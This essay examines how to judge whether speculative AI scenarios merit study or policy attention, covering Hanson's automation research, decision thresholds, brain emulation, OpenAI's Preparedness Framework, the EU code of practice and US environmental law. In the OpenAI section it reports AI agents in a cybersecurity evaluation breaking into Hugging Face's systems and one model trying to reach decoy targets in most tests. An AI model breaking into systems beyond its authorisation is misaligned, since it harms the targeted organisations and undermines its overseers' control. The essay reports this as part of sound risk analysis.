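Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, used O*NET, a database of American occupations in which people rate how automated each job is on a scale from one to five. Their data included 1,505 reports on 832 kinds of job between 1999 and 2019. They wanted to know which features of a job predict how automated it is, and whether those predictors had changed over time. If a new kind of automation had arrived, it should have affected different jobs from the old kind.

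Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation between jobs, while the 25 most useful job features explained about 55%. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, which is more relevant to factory automation than to artificial intelligence. The predictors did not change over the period. Jobs that became more automated showed no general change in pay or employment.

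Scholl and Hanson concluded that there was no sign yet of an automation revolution, and suggested that workers had little to fear if one came. The first conclusion fits their data, but the second goes well beyond it because most automation in the years they studied did not involve AI, as Hanson acknowledged to AI Impacts. A machine that takes over one task may leave a worker's pay unchanged, but that is little evidence about the effects of software that could do the entire job.

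The data on change are also sparse, with 1,505 reports on 832 jobs, or fewer than two per job over twenty years. In *Automation*, a blog post about the study, Hanson warned that the raters' standards may have drifted. If people in 2019 expected more of a "highly automated" job than people did in 1999, automation could have risen a great deal without changing the average rating. In a May 2025 note on *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson relayed Scholl's report that five more years of data made little difference to the results. The added data are useful evidence about the period when AI systems began to spread through offices, but they have the same weakness if the raters' standards kept drifting.

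Hanson also wrote essays on concepts that the project needed. In *How lumpy AI services?* (2019), he recalled Marx and Engels's prediction that a few huge firms would dominate the economy, and asked whether AI services will be similarly concentrated. *A Tangled Task Future* defines a task as "tangled" when it belongs to a dense network of tasks that people must coordinate closely. Presumably a firm can't hand such a task to a machine without reorganising the work around it. Both ideas apply to almost any kind of AI. The book that Open Philanthropy had hoped for does not appear to have followed, and there is no obvious case of another researcher using the project as a model.

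Hanson's scenario was about half right as a description of how AI has since developed. Several companies, in more than one country, build leading AI systems, so no single actor dominates. But his model of engineers adding one software package after another describes these systems badly. Programmers used to write separate software for each kind of task, whereas companies now spend enormous sums training one large neural network that can translate a letter, summarise a contract or write a program. Companies do still surround these networks with a lot of ordinary software.

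Some of his related views have held up no better. He told AI Impacts that intelligence consists mainly of many tools that are not fully general, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate is hard to defend now that general-purpose systems write working software from plain-English requests.

The record is less clear on Hanson's claim that progress is not "lumpy", meaning that it comes in many small steps instead of a few large ones. He said he would reconsider if a better architecture, the overall design of a system, improved performance by a factor of 10 or 100, but not if it added 10%. General-purpose networks were a large break with earlier software, but their abilities grew over many versions as companies used more data and computing power. Hanson had already noted that one striking advance in the game of Go looked less exceptional once analysts accounted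 for how much computing power it had used.

The funder's main worry was partly justified, since advanced AI did turn out to be very different from other software. It is less clear that this was foreseeable. Researchers already knew about deep learning, the method behind today's networks, when Hanson announced the grant. Readers raised it in the comments on his announcement, but one replied that it was not fundamentally different from existing practice. A careful funder in 2016 could have considered the scenario less likely because of deep learning, but probably could not have dismissed it.

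### When an "if" becomes a demand for attention

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to this way of thinking in a 2007 critique of writing about the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. In the arguments he criticized, a writer starts with an "if", for example that a device might one day connect brains directly to computers, and moves to a "then": such a device would threaten privacy, so ethicists must deal with it now. The writer has shown only that something is possible, but treats it as a problem that already needs attention. Nordmann thought that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that directing it at incredible futures takes it away from technologies that exist.

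This is partly a complaint about logic, because the writer has forgotten how unlikely the "if" may be. Hanson did not make this mistake, since his overall estimate of 10% allowed for the chance that his assumptions would fail. Sandberg still thought the book looked too much like the work Nordmann had criticised, because Hanson did so little to show that emulations were possible. He believed that someone could make a fairly strong case that they were, and wanted to see it.

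Sandberg also praised the book's detail for making the scenario feel much more urgent than a mere possibility. Nordmann's objection suggests that this urgency is a danger. A vivid account of emulations working for subsistence wages makes readers care about the problem without giving them evidence that it will arise. An author can reduce the danger by repeating the probability next to the conclusion, though probably few readers will remember the number as well as the story.

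The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to this criticism in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculative cases, scientific progress would lack ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would be off limits. She thought ethicists should concentrate on whatever would do most to promote what is valuable, rather than worry about how speculative it is. This is a good answer to the claim that present problems always come first, since a future problem may be much larger. It doesn't answer the complaint about logic, because the value of working on a future problem still depends partly on how likely it is.

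Nordmann could also say that ethicists should wait until the technology is closer. Hanson makes a similar argument about the risks of advanced AI, on the grounds that people who wait will know more and have more resources. In the interview with AI Impacts, he asked what people in the year 1000 could have done about nuclear war or social media addiction. He said that engineers study accidents that never happen, but they usually start from a specific design, such as the plans of a nuclear power station, and ask what happens if a particular pipe bursts. An abstract description gives them little to examine. He still wanted a small number of people to keep thinking about possible problems, at least to notice when serious work should begin.

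Hanson accepted one exception. If advanced AI could appear suddenly, people would have to prepare before they saw any sign of it. Suppose the average wait is two centuries and arrival is equally likely in every year. The chance is then 0.5% in any one year and about 5% over a decade, and Hanson agreed that even a 0.5% chance would be a reason to do something. If progress comes in small steps, the arrival date will vary much less around the average, and people will probably see it coming. Hanson thought sudden arrival unlikely, but his reasoning gives a strong argument for studying it, because waiting is most dangerous in that case.

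Of the three original defences, the argument from reusable data holds up best against Nordmann's objection, because twenty years of ratings describe real jobs whether or not the scenario happens. But a funder who wants such data can pay for it directly, so the data count in favour of studying an unlikely scenario only if that work showed researchers what to collect. Tractability holds up least well on its own, because being easy to answer does not make a question worth time that someone could spend on a present problem.

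Hanson's argument about similar futures holds for conclusions that depend on few assumptions, such as the fall in wages. It is much weaker for the return to conservative values, which requires several assumptions to be true at once. Even a reader who accepts all of Hanson's reasoning could sensibly prepare for lower wages and ignore the predicted change in values.

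## What tests show whether a scenario is relevant?

A reader who prepares for only some of Hanson's conclusions is judging which ones are relevant, and needs a way to check that judgement. A relevance test is a criterion for deciding whether a scenario should affect a given decision or deserves study. Seven tests cover most arguments about relevance: coherence, probability, decision, leverage, timing, carry-over and contortion. A scenario can do well on one test and badly on another.

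### Coherence

A scenario passes the coherence test if its events are possible and can happen together. If they can't, its probability is zero and planning for it is a waste of time. The five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government's science office (GO-Science) built from six major uncertainties, are meant to be coherent in this sense. They deliberately leave out any new AI policy by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. It is implausible that the government would do nothing about AI until 2030, but a gap like this does no harm as long as readers know about it.

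Probabilities can also be incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives human extinction from AI a 1% chance, a large AI accident beforehand a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the accident happens. The last two figures imply a 2% chance that both happen, which is more than the 1% she gave to extinction in total. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) report in *Conditional Trees* that even forecasters with excellent records often made this mistake at first.

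Coherence is a weak test because many silly stories are consistent. It can also lead analysts to reject a scenario that is coherent but contradicts their theory. In 2016, someone who shared Hanson's view of intelligence as many specialised tools might have called a future with today's general-purpose systems incoherent.

### The probability of a cluster

A test of a scenario's relevance should use the combined probability of all the scenarios in which its conclusions would be useful. GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of each of its five scenarios, so asking which one will come true exactly would make little sense.

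For practical purposes, a scenario's probability depends on what it is used for, because it is the combined probability of all the versions that support the same conclusion. A plan for paying benefits to millions of newly unemployed office workers would help whether the job losses came in 2029 or 2033, and whether one company or five sold the software. If there are 200 such versions and each has a 0.05% chance, together they have a 10% chance. A plan for defending one particular data centre against sabotage would be useful in far fewer of them.

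An analyst may find that even the cluster is extremely improbable and drop it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a reason for caution when they examined physicists' arguments that particle accelerators would not destroy the Earth. A tiny estimate is no safer than the reasoning behind it. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the reasoning is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

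Suppose the physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that their argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious error, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it does. The last two figures are invented, but they put the overall risk at about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the physicists calculated. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of error, so a more precise version of the same calculation would hardly help. The physicists would do better to check the argument or find a second one that doesn't share its assumptions.

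This doesn't make every improbable scenario worth attention. The disaster may still be extremely unlikely if the argument is wrong, and there is usually little evidence for estimating its probability in that case. The same doubt applies to high estimates. An analyst who gives her own scenario a 20% chance may have reasoned badly too, and correcting for that could lower the figure.

### Would anyone act differently?

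To apply the decision test, an analyst looks for someone who would do something different because of the scenario. Suppose a finance ministry gives a 5% chance to a sudden collapse in office employment. It could write an emergency plan for paying benefits to all the new claimants. Compared with doing nothing, the plan gains G if the collapse happens and loses L if it doesn't, mostly in staff time. With p as the probability of the collapse, the plan pays when:

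pG > (1 − p)L

Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, so the condition is:

p > L / (G + L)

If G is 100 and L is 2, the threshold is 2/102, or about 2%. The collapse has a 5% chance, so the ministry should write the plan. But suppose hiring and training the extra staff now would also gain 100 units in a collapse but lose 10 otherwise. The threshold is then 10/110, or about 9%, so the ministry should not hire them now.

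The collapse is equally likely in both cases but relevant to only one of the decisions, so no single probability floor, such as ignoring anything below 5%, can be right for all decisions. The right floor depends on how G compares with L. If the gain is a thousand times the loss, acting is worthwhile even at a probability of 0.1%.

L has to include whatever the staff or money would otherwise have achieved. It is small when a ministry has idle officials write a plan, but may be large when the ministry is in the middle of a banking crisis.

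The weakness of this test is that advocates can choose the value of G. Someone who claims an action would gain a billion units can justify spending two units on it even if the probability of success is one in 500 million. It is worth checking how they estimated the gain before accepting such a conclusion.

### What is the analysis itself worth?

We can use the same reasoning to decide whether a study of the scenario is worth funding. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision, and it is zero if nothing we could learn would change the decision.

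Suppose a study has a 25% chance of raising the ministry's estimate from 5% to 17%, and a 75% chance of lowering it to 1%. The two results have to average 5%, because a ministry that expected the study to raise its estimate should have raised it already. Without the study, the ministry would not hire the extra staff. It would hire them after the higher result, for an expected gain of:

0.17 × 100 − 0.83 × 10 = 8.7

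This happens a quarter of the time, so the study is worth about 2.2 units. The value is different for cheaper actions:

| Loss if there is no collapse (L) | Threshold | Best choice without the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Do nothing | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.0% | Act | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | Act | 0 |

In the second row, the study helps only by stopping the ministry from acting after the lower result. In the last row, the ministry would act whatever the study found, so the study has no value for this decision.

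A conditional analysis is more likely to change G than p, because it examines what would happen if the scenario came about. Suppose the emergency plan is equally likely to gain 200 units or nothing, and a study of the benefits system could show which. The study would be worth 0.95 units, because half of the time it would save the ministry from writing a useless plan.

These calculations include only the actions already listed. A study can also reveal an option nobody had considered, and this may be its most useful result. Even if the calculated value is zero, it is worth spending an afternoon looking for other decisions the study could affect.

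### Which events would change experts' minds?

Listing every decision is impractical for a topic as large as AI risk. McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute instead looked for future events that would most change people's beliefs. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 specialists on AI and its risks and three forecasters with excellent records, for about an hour each.

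Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change this estimate, usually for three successive dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and ends in revised probabilities of extinction. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to one of the top-scoring questions.

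A team of question writers turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions with detailed rules for settling each one. One was whether AI systems would restrict people's lives on a large scale by 2030. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems stopped at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

After a quick round of one-minute forecasts to narrow the list, eight skilled forecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The score for an event c and the outcome U, here extinction, is:

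[P(c) × D₁ + P(not c) × D₂] / H

D₁ measures how far the forecast of U would move if c happened, and D₂ how far it would move if c did not. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. H, the entropy of the original forecast, measures its uncertainty. An event would score 100% if learning whether it had happened always settled whether extinction would occur, and 0% if it never changed the forecast.

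For example, one forecaster gave the restrictions on people's lives a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if the restrictions happened. The question scores about 25% because that revision is so large, even though the event is improbable.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. For events by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but with so few forecasters this could be due to chance. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it and the world would then fail to reduce the danger. Its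 average score was 6.3%. A question about a language model beating a top chess player scored almost zero.

The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions. The researchers chose most of them after a round designed to find informative questions, while they chose the others for popularity. The averages are also fragile. The question about restrictions on people's lives averaged 3.6%, but the average falls to about 0.5% without one of the eight forecasters, who scored it at 25%. That forecaster's answers in the one-minute round had implied a score of only 1.8%. Across all the questions about 2030, scores from the two rounds were almost unrelated, although they agreed closely for later dates.

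An event's relevance also depends on whose mind it would change. The eight forecasters gave extinction a probability of 0.25% on average. Eleven specialists, who gave it 17% on average, rated some of the same questions. The most informative question for the specialists was whether the world would still lack a highly capable and demonstrably safe AI in 2070. It scored 14.7% with them and 0.4% with the forecasters.

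McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information", but it measures changes in belief rather than gains from better decisions. If the threshold for acting is 2%, someone whose estimate rises from 0.25% to 1% should still do nothing, even though her estimate has quadrupled. A rise from 1.9% to 2.1% would barely affect the score but would change the decision. The method is a good way to find what people disagree about, but a ministry would still have to compare the answers with its own thresholds.

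### Would the action work?

Leverage is how much good a given effort would do if the scenario came about, and it determines G in the formula above. A scenario may be likely and very important but have no leverage, because none of the available actions would help.

A government has to estimate leverage separately for each scenario, because a policy that helps in one may fail in another. For example, retraining could help workers displaced by AI move to new kinds of jobs, as many did after earlier waves of automation, but AI Futures Project points out that it fails if AI can do all mental work as well as people can. An accountant who retrained as a programmer would still be competing with AI. She could become an electrician, but there may not be enough manual jobs for everyone, and AI researchers may soon build robots that can do those too. In a milder scenario, where AI replaces accountants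 but not nurses, the same retraining programme could be very useful.

Leverage also depends on who is acting. A charity with a million dollars can't make a leading AI company wait six months, but it could pay for a legal study of a problem that nobody else is working on. The first study of a neglected problem often produces the easiest and most useful results. But people may have neglected the problem because they tried and made no progress.

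Estimates of leverage are hard to check, mainly because they concern a world that nobody has seen and usually come from the people who want to act. Asking for details can help. AI Futures Project gives the example of someone who calls for advanced AI to be a democratic, multinational project. If he tries to write a scenario in which this happens, he may discover that he has no particular institution in mind.

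### Can the work wait?

Work passes the timing test if it has to begin before anyone can tell that the scenario is under way. Hanson's case for waiting implies that most work on the risks of advanced AI fails this test. In his interview with AI Impacts, he said it makes sense to build a field only shortly before using it, in reply to the argument that researchers should build up AI safety early so that it exists when people need it. He added that if people warn about AI for decades before it causes serious problems, the public may come to dismiss the warnings as false alarms and ignore them when the danger is real.

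Waiting to prepare is safe if the preparation will take less time than the warning allows. Suppose a health agency would see clear signs that criminals were using AI to design viruses two years before the first attack. If the agency needs six years to build a monitoring network, it has to start four years before the signs appear. A legal opinion that takes two months can wait until the signs appear.

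Some AI strategy researchers now give another reason to wait. Within a few years, AI may be able to do a hundred times as much research on these questions as people can today. These researchers would leave questions such as how to divide up distant galaxies until then, and concentrate on what people must decide sooner, such as how to keep courts and elections working while AI spreads.

But the help may not arrive in time. AI could become good at engineering long before it is good at political or philosophical questions, or the company with the best system might not share it. If q is the probability that help comes in time and makes today's work unnecessary, today's work is worth (1 − q) times what it would otherwise be worth. A q of 50% halves its value, but research topics can easily differ in value by more than a factor of two, so a 50% chance of later help is often too little reason to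 abandon the better topic. Anyone who does the work now should write it for a world in which the help never came, because that is the only world where people will need it.

The timing test is easy to abuse because there is nearly always an argument for waiting. It relies on people recognising the warning signs and agreeing about them while there is still time to prepare, which they may not do. A brief initial study of a problem gives some protection if waiting turns out to be a mistake.

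### Small changes and large contortions

The actual future will differ from the scenario, so an analyst should apply the carry-over test, which means changing the assumptions slightly and checking which conclusions still hold. Suppose a plan requires the leading AI company to stop for six weeks to check its newest model. In the scenario, the company is two months ahead of its nearest rival, so it can stop without losing its lead. The plan would also work with a lead of five months, but not with one of three weeks. If nobody can measure the lead to within a month, the plan is much less secure than it looks in the scenario.

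The AI Futures Project writes scenarios with different starting conditions partly for this reason, and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. Some planners go further and test a policy against futures that have little in common. The five scenarios in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* range from a new "AI winter", a period in which progress and investment collapse, to an intelligence explosion. A policy that fails in one of those extremes may still work in every close variant of the scenario it was meant for.

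A conclusion that holds however the scenario is changed may be too obvious to need a scenario, such as the advice that governments should employ people who understand AI. Some precautions are also worth taking even though they seldom help. The owner of a fire extinguisher will probably never need it, but it is cheap and the possible loss from a fire is large.

The contortion test starts from a proposal instead of a scenario. In a footnote, AI Futures Project suggests adding the proposal to one's default picture of the future and seeing whether the outcome changes. If it doesn't, which is acceptable for a small measure, the next step is to look for a scenario in which the proposal does matter and ask how likely that scenario is and how far one had to twist the expected story "into a pretzel" to get there.

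For example, a hotline for employees of AI companies to report dangerous experiments makes a difference only if an employee notices the danger, would not have reported it some other way, persuades the regulator, and does so early enough for the regulator to stop the experiment. If each of these conditions has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the hotline makes a difference for about 6% of dangerous experiments. That may well be enough to justify it, since none of the conditions is strange and the hotline costs little. Listing the conditions and estimating their probabilities is most useful for people who chose a policy first and then looked for a scenario to justify it.

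This test depends on the expected future being roughly right. In 2019, a hospital manager who wanted to buy masks for a pandemic had to imagine a year very unlike the previous ten. Her proposal would have looked contorted to colleagues who expected another ordinary year.

### Brain emulation as the first human-level AI

Hanson's scenario, in which the first human-level AI is a whole brain emulation, is a good case for trying all seven tests because forecasters have estimated its probability and neuroscientists have recently reviewed the research. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) count a model as an emulation only if it behaves like the brain for the same underlying reasons. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down.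 An emulation of her brain would remember the event if she did, and would otherwise report having no memory of it.

To build a brain emulation, researchers have to record the activity of neurons in a living brain, map the connections between neurons in a preserved brain, and combine the results in a computer model. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the capacity to record activity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and scientists have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains. But nobody has yet recorded every signal from nearly all the neurons of any animal at once. It is also unclear which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

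Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and neurons in mammals are larger and harder to trace. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, estimates that a full emulation is three to eight years away for a fruit fly or zebrafish brain and a few decades away for a human one. Asimov Press' essay *Building Brains on a Computer* also puts a human emulation within decades rather than years.

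The scenario passes the coherence test, though with some difficulty. Nothing known rules out emulation. But brain mapping has become cheaper partly because AI now traces the neurons. If AI keeps improving quickly, mapping will get easier still, and some other kind of AI will probably reach human level first. For emulation to come first, AI must be good enough to map a human brain but stay below human level for decades. This might happen if governments banned larger general-purpose systems but allowed specialised scientific tools.

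The scenario does badly on probability. In an October 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), 434 forecasters gave it a 1.3% chance. This figure roughly assumes that human-level digital intelligence exists by 2060, because the question has no answer otherwise. The estimate for Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. The forecasters could be reasoning badly, but if there is a 2% chance that their reasoning is worthless, this adds at most two percentage points to the scenario's probability.

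At 1.3%, the threshold formula requires a gain about 76 times as large as the possible loss. A large research programme on the economy of emulations would be unlikely to meet that threshold, but a short legal study of who may copy a scan of someone's brain might. Many decisions would be the same whichever kind of AI comes first. For example, a funder of neuroscience would still have good reasons to support work on fly brains, such as learning how memory works. The forecasters in the conditional trees study rated the same Metaculus question at 0.23% of the maximum score, so learning the answer would hardly change their view of extinction either.

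Leverage looks much better. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so one more researcher or a modest grant can make a real difference. Some people also hope that an AI built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values. However, influencing the field is much easier than helping it overtake the AI industry.

When to start work on a scenario depends on what someone wants to achieve. Hanson expected few economic warning signs before emulations arrived, but there should be scientific ones. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. A lawyer who waited for a convincing mouse emulation before studying the rights of human emulations would probably still have years to study them. Anyone who wants emulation to arrive before other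 human-level AI can't wait, because the work may take decades and other AI research is already far ahead.

The fall in wages carries over well to other scenarios because other kinds of AI could also cause it. Questions about who owns a copied mind remain relevant if emulations arrive after other AI, but not if they never arrive.

The scenario is severely contorted, almost entirely because of one assumption. Suppose, with invented figures, that other AI has a 5% chance of stalling for long enough. Three more things must then hold: scanning is affordable, researchers can infer what neurons do from their structure, and the amount of biological detail is manageable. Suppose each has a 60% chance given everything before it. The chance of all four is about 1.1%. Without the stall, the chance of the other three is about 22%. Most proposals about emulation don't need it to arrive before other AI,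 so their supporters could drop the stall and lose very little.

This changes the result for the legal study. Say it gains G if emulation comes first, which has a 1.3% chance, and half as much if emulation comes later, to which we might give 30%. In the remaining 68.7% of cases it loses L. It then pays when:

0.013 × G + 0.30 × G/2 > 0.687 × L

Carry-over strengthens the case for paying for the study, because the gain now has to be only about four times the loss, instead of 76 times. But most of the added value comes from futures in which emulation is still decades away and other advanced AI arrives first. Lawyers in those futures would have plenty of time to do the study, and probably very capable AI to help them, which is a reason to put the study off. A funder could reasonably pay for a few weeks of work now to find out whether any of the legal questions need an early answer, and leave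 the rest until someone has emulated a mouse.

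## Which scenarios must AI companies and public agencies consider?

A private funder can choose its own tests for which scenarios are relevant and drop any of them whenever it likes. Some organisations have less freedom because they have published rules about which scenarios they will examine, as OpenAI has, or because a government has imposed such rules on them. The European Union has a code of practice for the most advanced AI models, and American agencies have argued in court since the 1980s about which environmental disasters they must analyse before approving a project.

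### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tests its models for a few dangerous capabilities before each major release, and prepares safeguards for when a model becomes too capable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability joins this short list of "Tracked Categories" only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from advanced AI to severe harm.
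- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** the same people could not have done it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people suffer the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

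The criteria include no minimum probability, since a harm counts as plausible once OpenAI can describe a path to it. The fixed date of 2021 is sensible because every release would look like a small step if OpenAI compared each model with the tools people had a month earlier. A large danger could then build up without any single model counting as new.

One harm that qualifies is a biological attack by someone with only basic technical training. Such an attack has five stages, from the first idea to the release of the pathogen, and OpenAI has tests that cover all of them. It could kill thousands, and nobody can recall a virus after its release. Someone with so little training would have struggled to carry out the attack in 2021.

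OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), but dropped it in 2025. The company explained that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria and that many need society-wide solutions. It now relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse instead.

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical explanation, the fifth criterion. He accepts the reasoning behind it, that preparing for a harm is less urgent if people can deal with it after it starts. But people whom an AI has persuaded may not want to undo the damage. The obstacle may instead be severity, because the sentence that excludes persuasion also refers to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A swung election could do enormous damage, but it would be hard to trace thousands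 of deaths to it. Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI published its conclusion without scoring persuasion on each criterion.

OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons from its main list to its "Research Categories", where it develops tests and studies how the harm might happen but doesn't apply the full system of thresholds and safeguards. It says that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that a builder would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. It nevertheless considers nuclear risks likely to be substantially more severe, and promises to prioritise research on them.

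Long-range autonomy, another Research Category, is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. In 2025 OpenAI thought it had not yet worked out how this could cause severe harm well enough to track the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

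OpenAI then turned the hardest tasks from that evaluation into a test with decoy targets, described in *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and the newer Astra never did. Tracking autonomy earlier might not have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI built this test within about seven weeks of having a reason to. A harm may be hard to measure partly because nobody has tried much, and a company has less reason to try if the harm is not on its list.

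OpenAI has good reasons for keeping the list short. It set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and attention to any risk takes a lot of resources. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

### Has OpenAI replaced the criteria?

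OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each tracked capability. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical".

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, which it would "evolve". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. Two weeks later OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, in an announcement that still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. In November, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI assessed its next models using the same three categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and the same thresholds.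 The five criteria therefore appear to still be in force, and the first Critical model seems to have arrived before the update OpenAI had expected to make.

### Scenarios under the European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that come from the models' unusual capabilities. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that sets out one way to comply, but companies can decline to sign it and show compliance in another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

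The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For every risk they identify, they must then develop scenarios in which it comes about.

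The chapter sets no minimum number of scenarios and gives no template. Both the number and the level of detail must be "appropriate", which roughly means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The drafters reasoned that a fixed procedure might soon be out of date because the best assessment methods are still changing. They also expect signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

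A scenario probably has enough detail when someone can derive a test from it. "AI manipulates voters" is too vague. A more detailed scenario is that a foreign agency uses a model to run 50,000 fake accounts in the month before an election. The model would have to write convincing messages, adapt them to each reader and avoid detection by the platform. The AI company can test each of these abilities and check whether its own monitoring would notice one customer producing so many political messages.

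The company must build on the scenarios when it models how the harm could unfold, and it uses the result to estimate the harm's probability and severity. These estimates may be purely qualitative, such as an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards or hold the AI model back.

A company can also lose an exemption by identifying a new scenario. If a model is similar to an earlier one that has proved safe, the company can skip some of the work, including evaluation by independent outsiders, unless it foresees a materially different way for the harm to happen. Companies therefore have a reason not to look very hard for new scenarios, and the word "appropriate" is so loose that a regulator would have difficulty showing that they should have found one.

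OpenAI's response suggests that the open-ended search is the weaker part of the duty. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its public summary for the EU code and for a Californian law on advanced AI. The summary covers only the four compulsory risks. OpenAI may have considered others in private, but the public can't tell which ones it rejected or why.

### The worst case in American environmental law

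The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued regulations for cases where information was missing. If an agency could not learn something important about a project's possible harm, or could learn it only at exorbitant cost, it had to weigh the need for the project against the risk. If it still wanted to go ahead, it had to publish a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

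The courts took this literally. In Sierra Club v. Sigler (1983), a case about a planned oil port at Galveston, Texas, a federal appeals court ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse a supertanker losing its entire cargo in the bay. The Corps had objected that such an accident was very unlikely.

The rule's critics pointed out that it set no limit on how unlikely a worst case could be. Anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune, such as a storm that stops the clean-up ships from leaving port, and each addition makes the case less likely. The Council came to believe that agencies were putting effort into speculation and that extreme cases were distorting their decisions.

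In 1986 the US Council on Environmental Quality replaced the requirement for a worst case analysis. An agency that could not get the information it needed now had to state what was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the likely effects using generally accepted scientific methods. It had to consider effects including low-probability catastrophes, as long as the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not based on pure conjecture, and was "within the rule of reason".

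The change made the test how well someone could support a scenario, rather than how bad its outcome might be. A supertanker spill still qualifies because engineers know how tankers break up and how oil spreads, but a scenario that depends on an unknown chemical reaction in the bay does not qualify, however terrible the result.

The Supreme Court upheld the change in Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), a dispute over a ski resort in Washington State. A lower court had ordered the Forest Service to write a worst case analysis. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the National Environmental Policy Act had never required one and that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reasons for its new rule. It added that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency that has honestly described a possible catastrophe may still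 approve the project.

The 1986 rule no longer applies across the government. In January 2025 President Trump directed the Council's chairman to propose rescinding its regulations, and in April the Council removed all of them. The Act still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but no government-wide regulation now defines these to include unlikely catastrophes. Agencies can keep similar wording in their own procedures. Judges can still read the Act to cover such catastrophes, but they have had less room to do so since May 2025, when the Supreme Court held in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County that courts must defer substantially to agencies on the scope of a review.

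### What a scenario needs instead of a number

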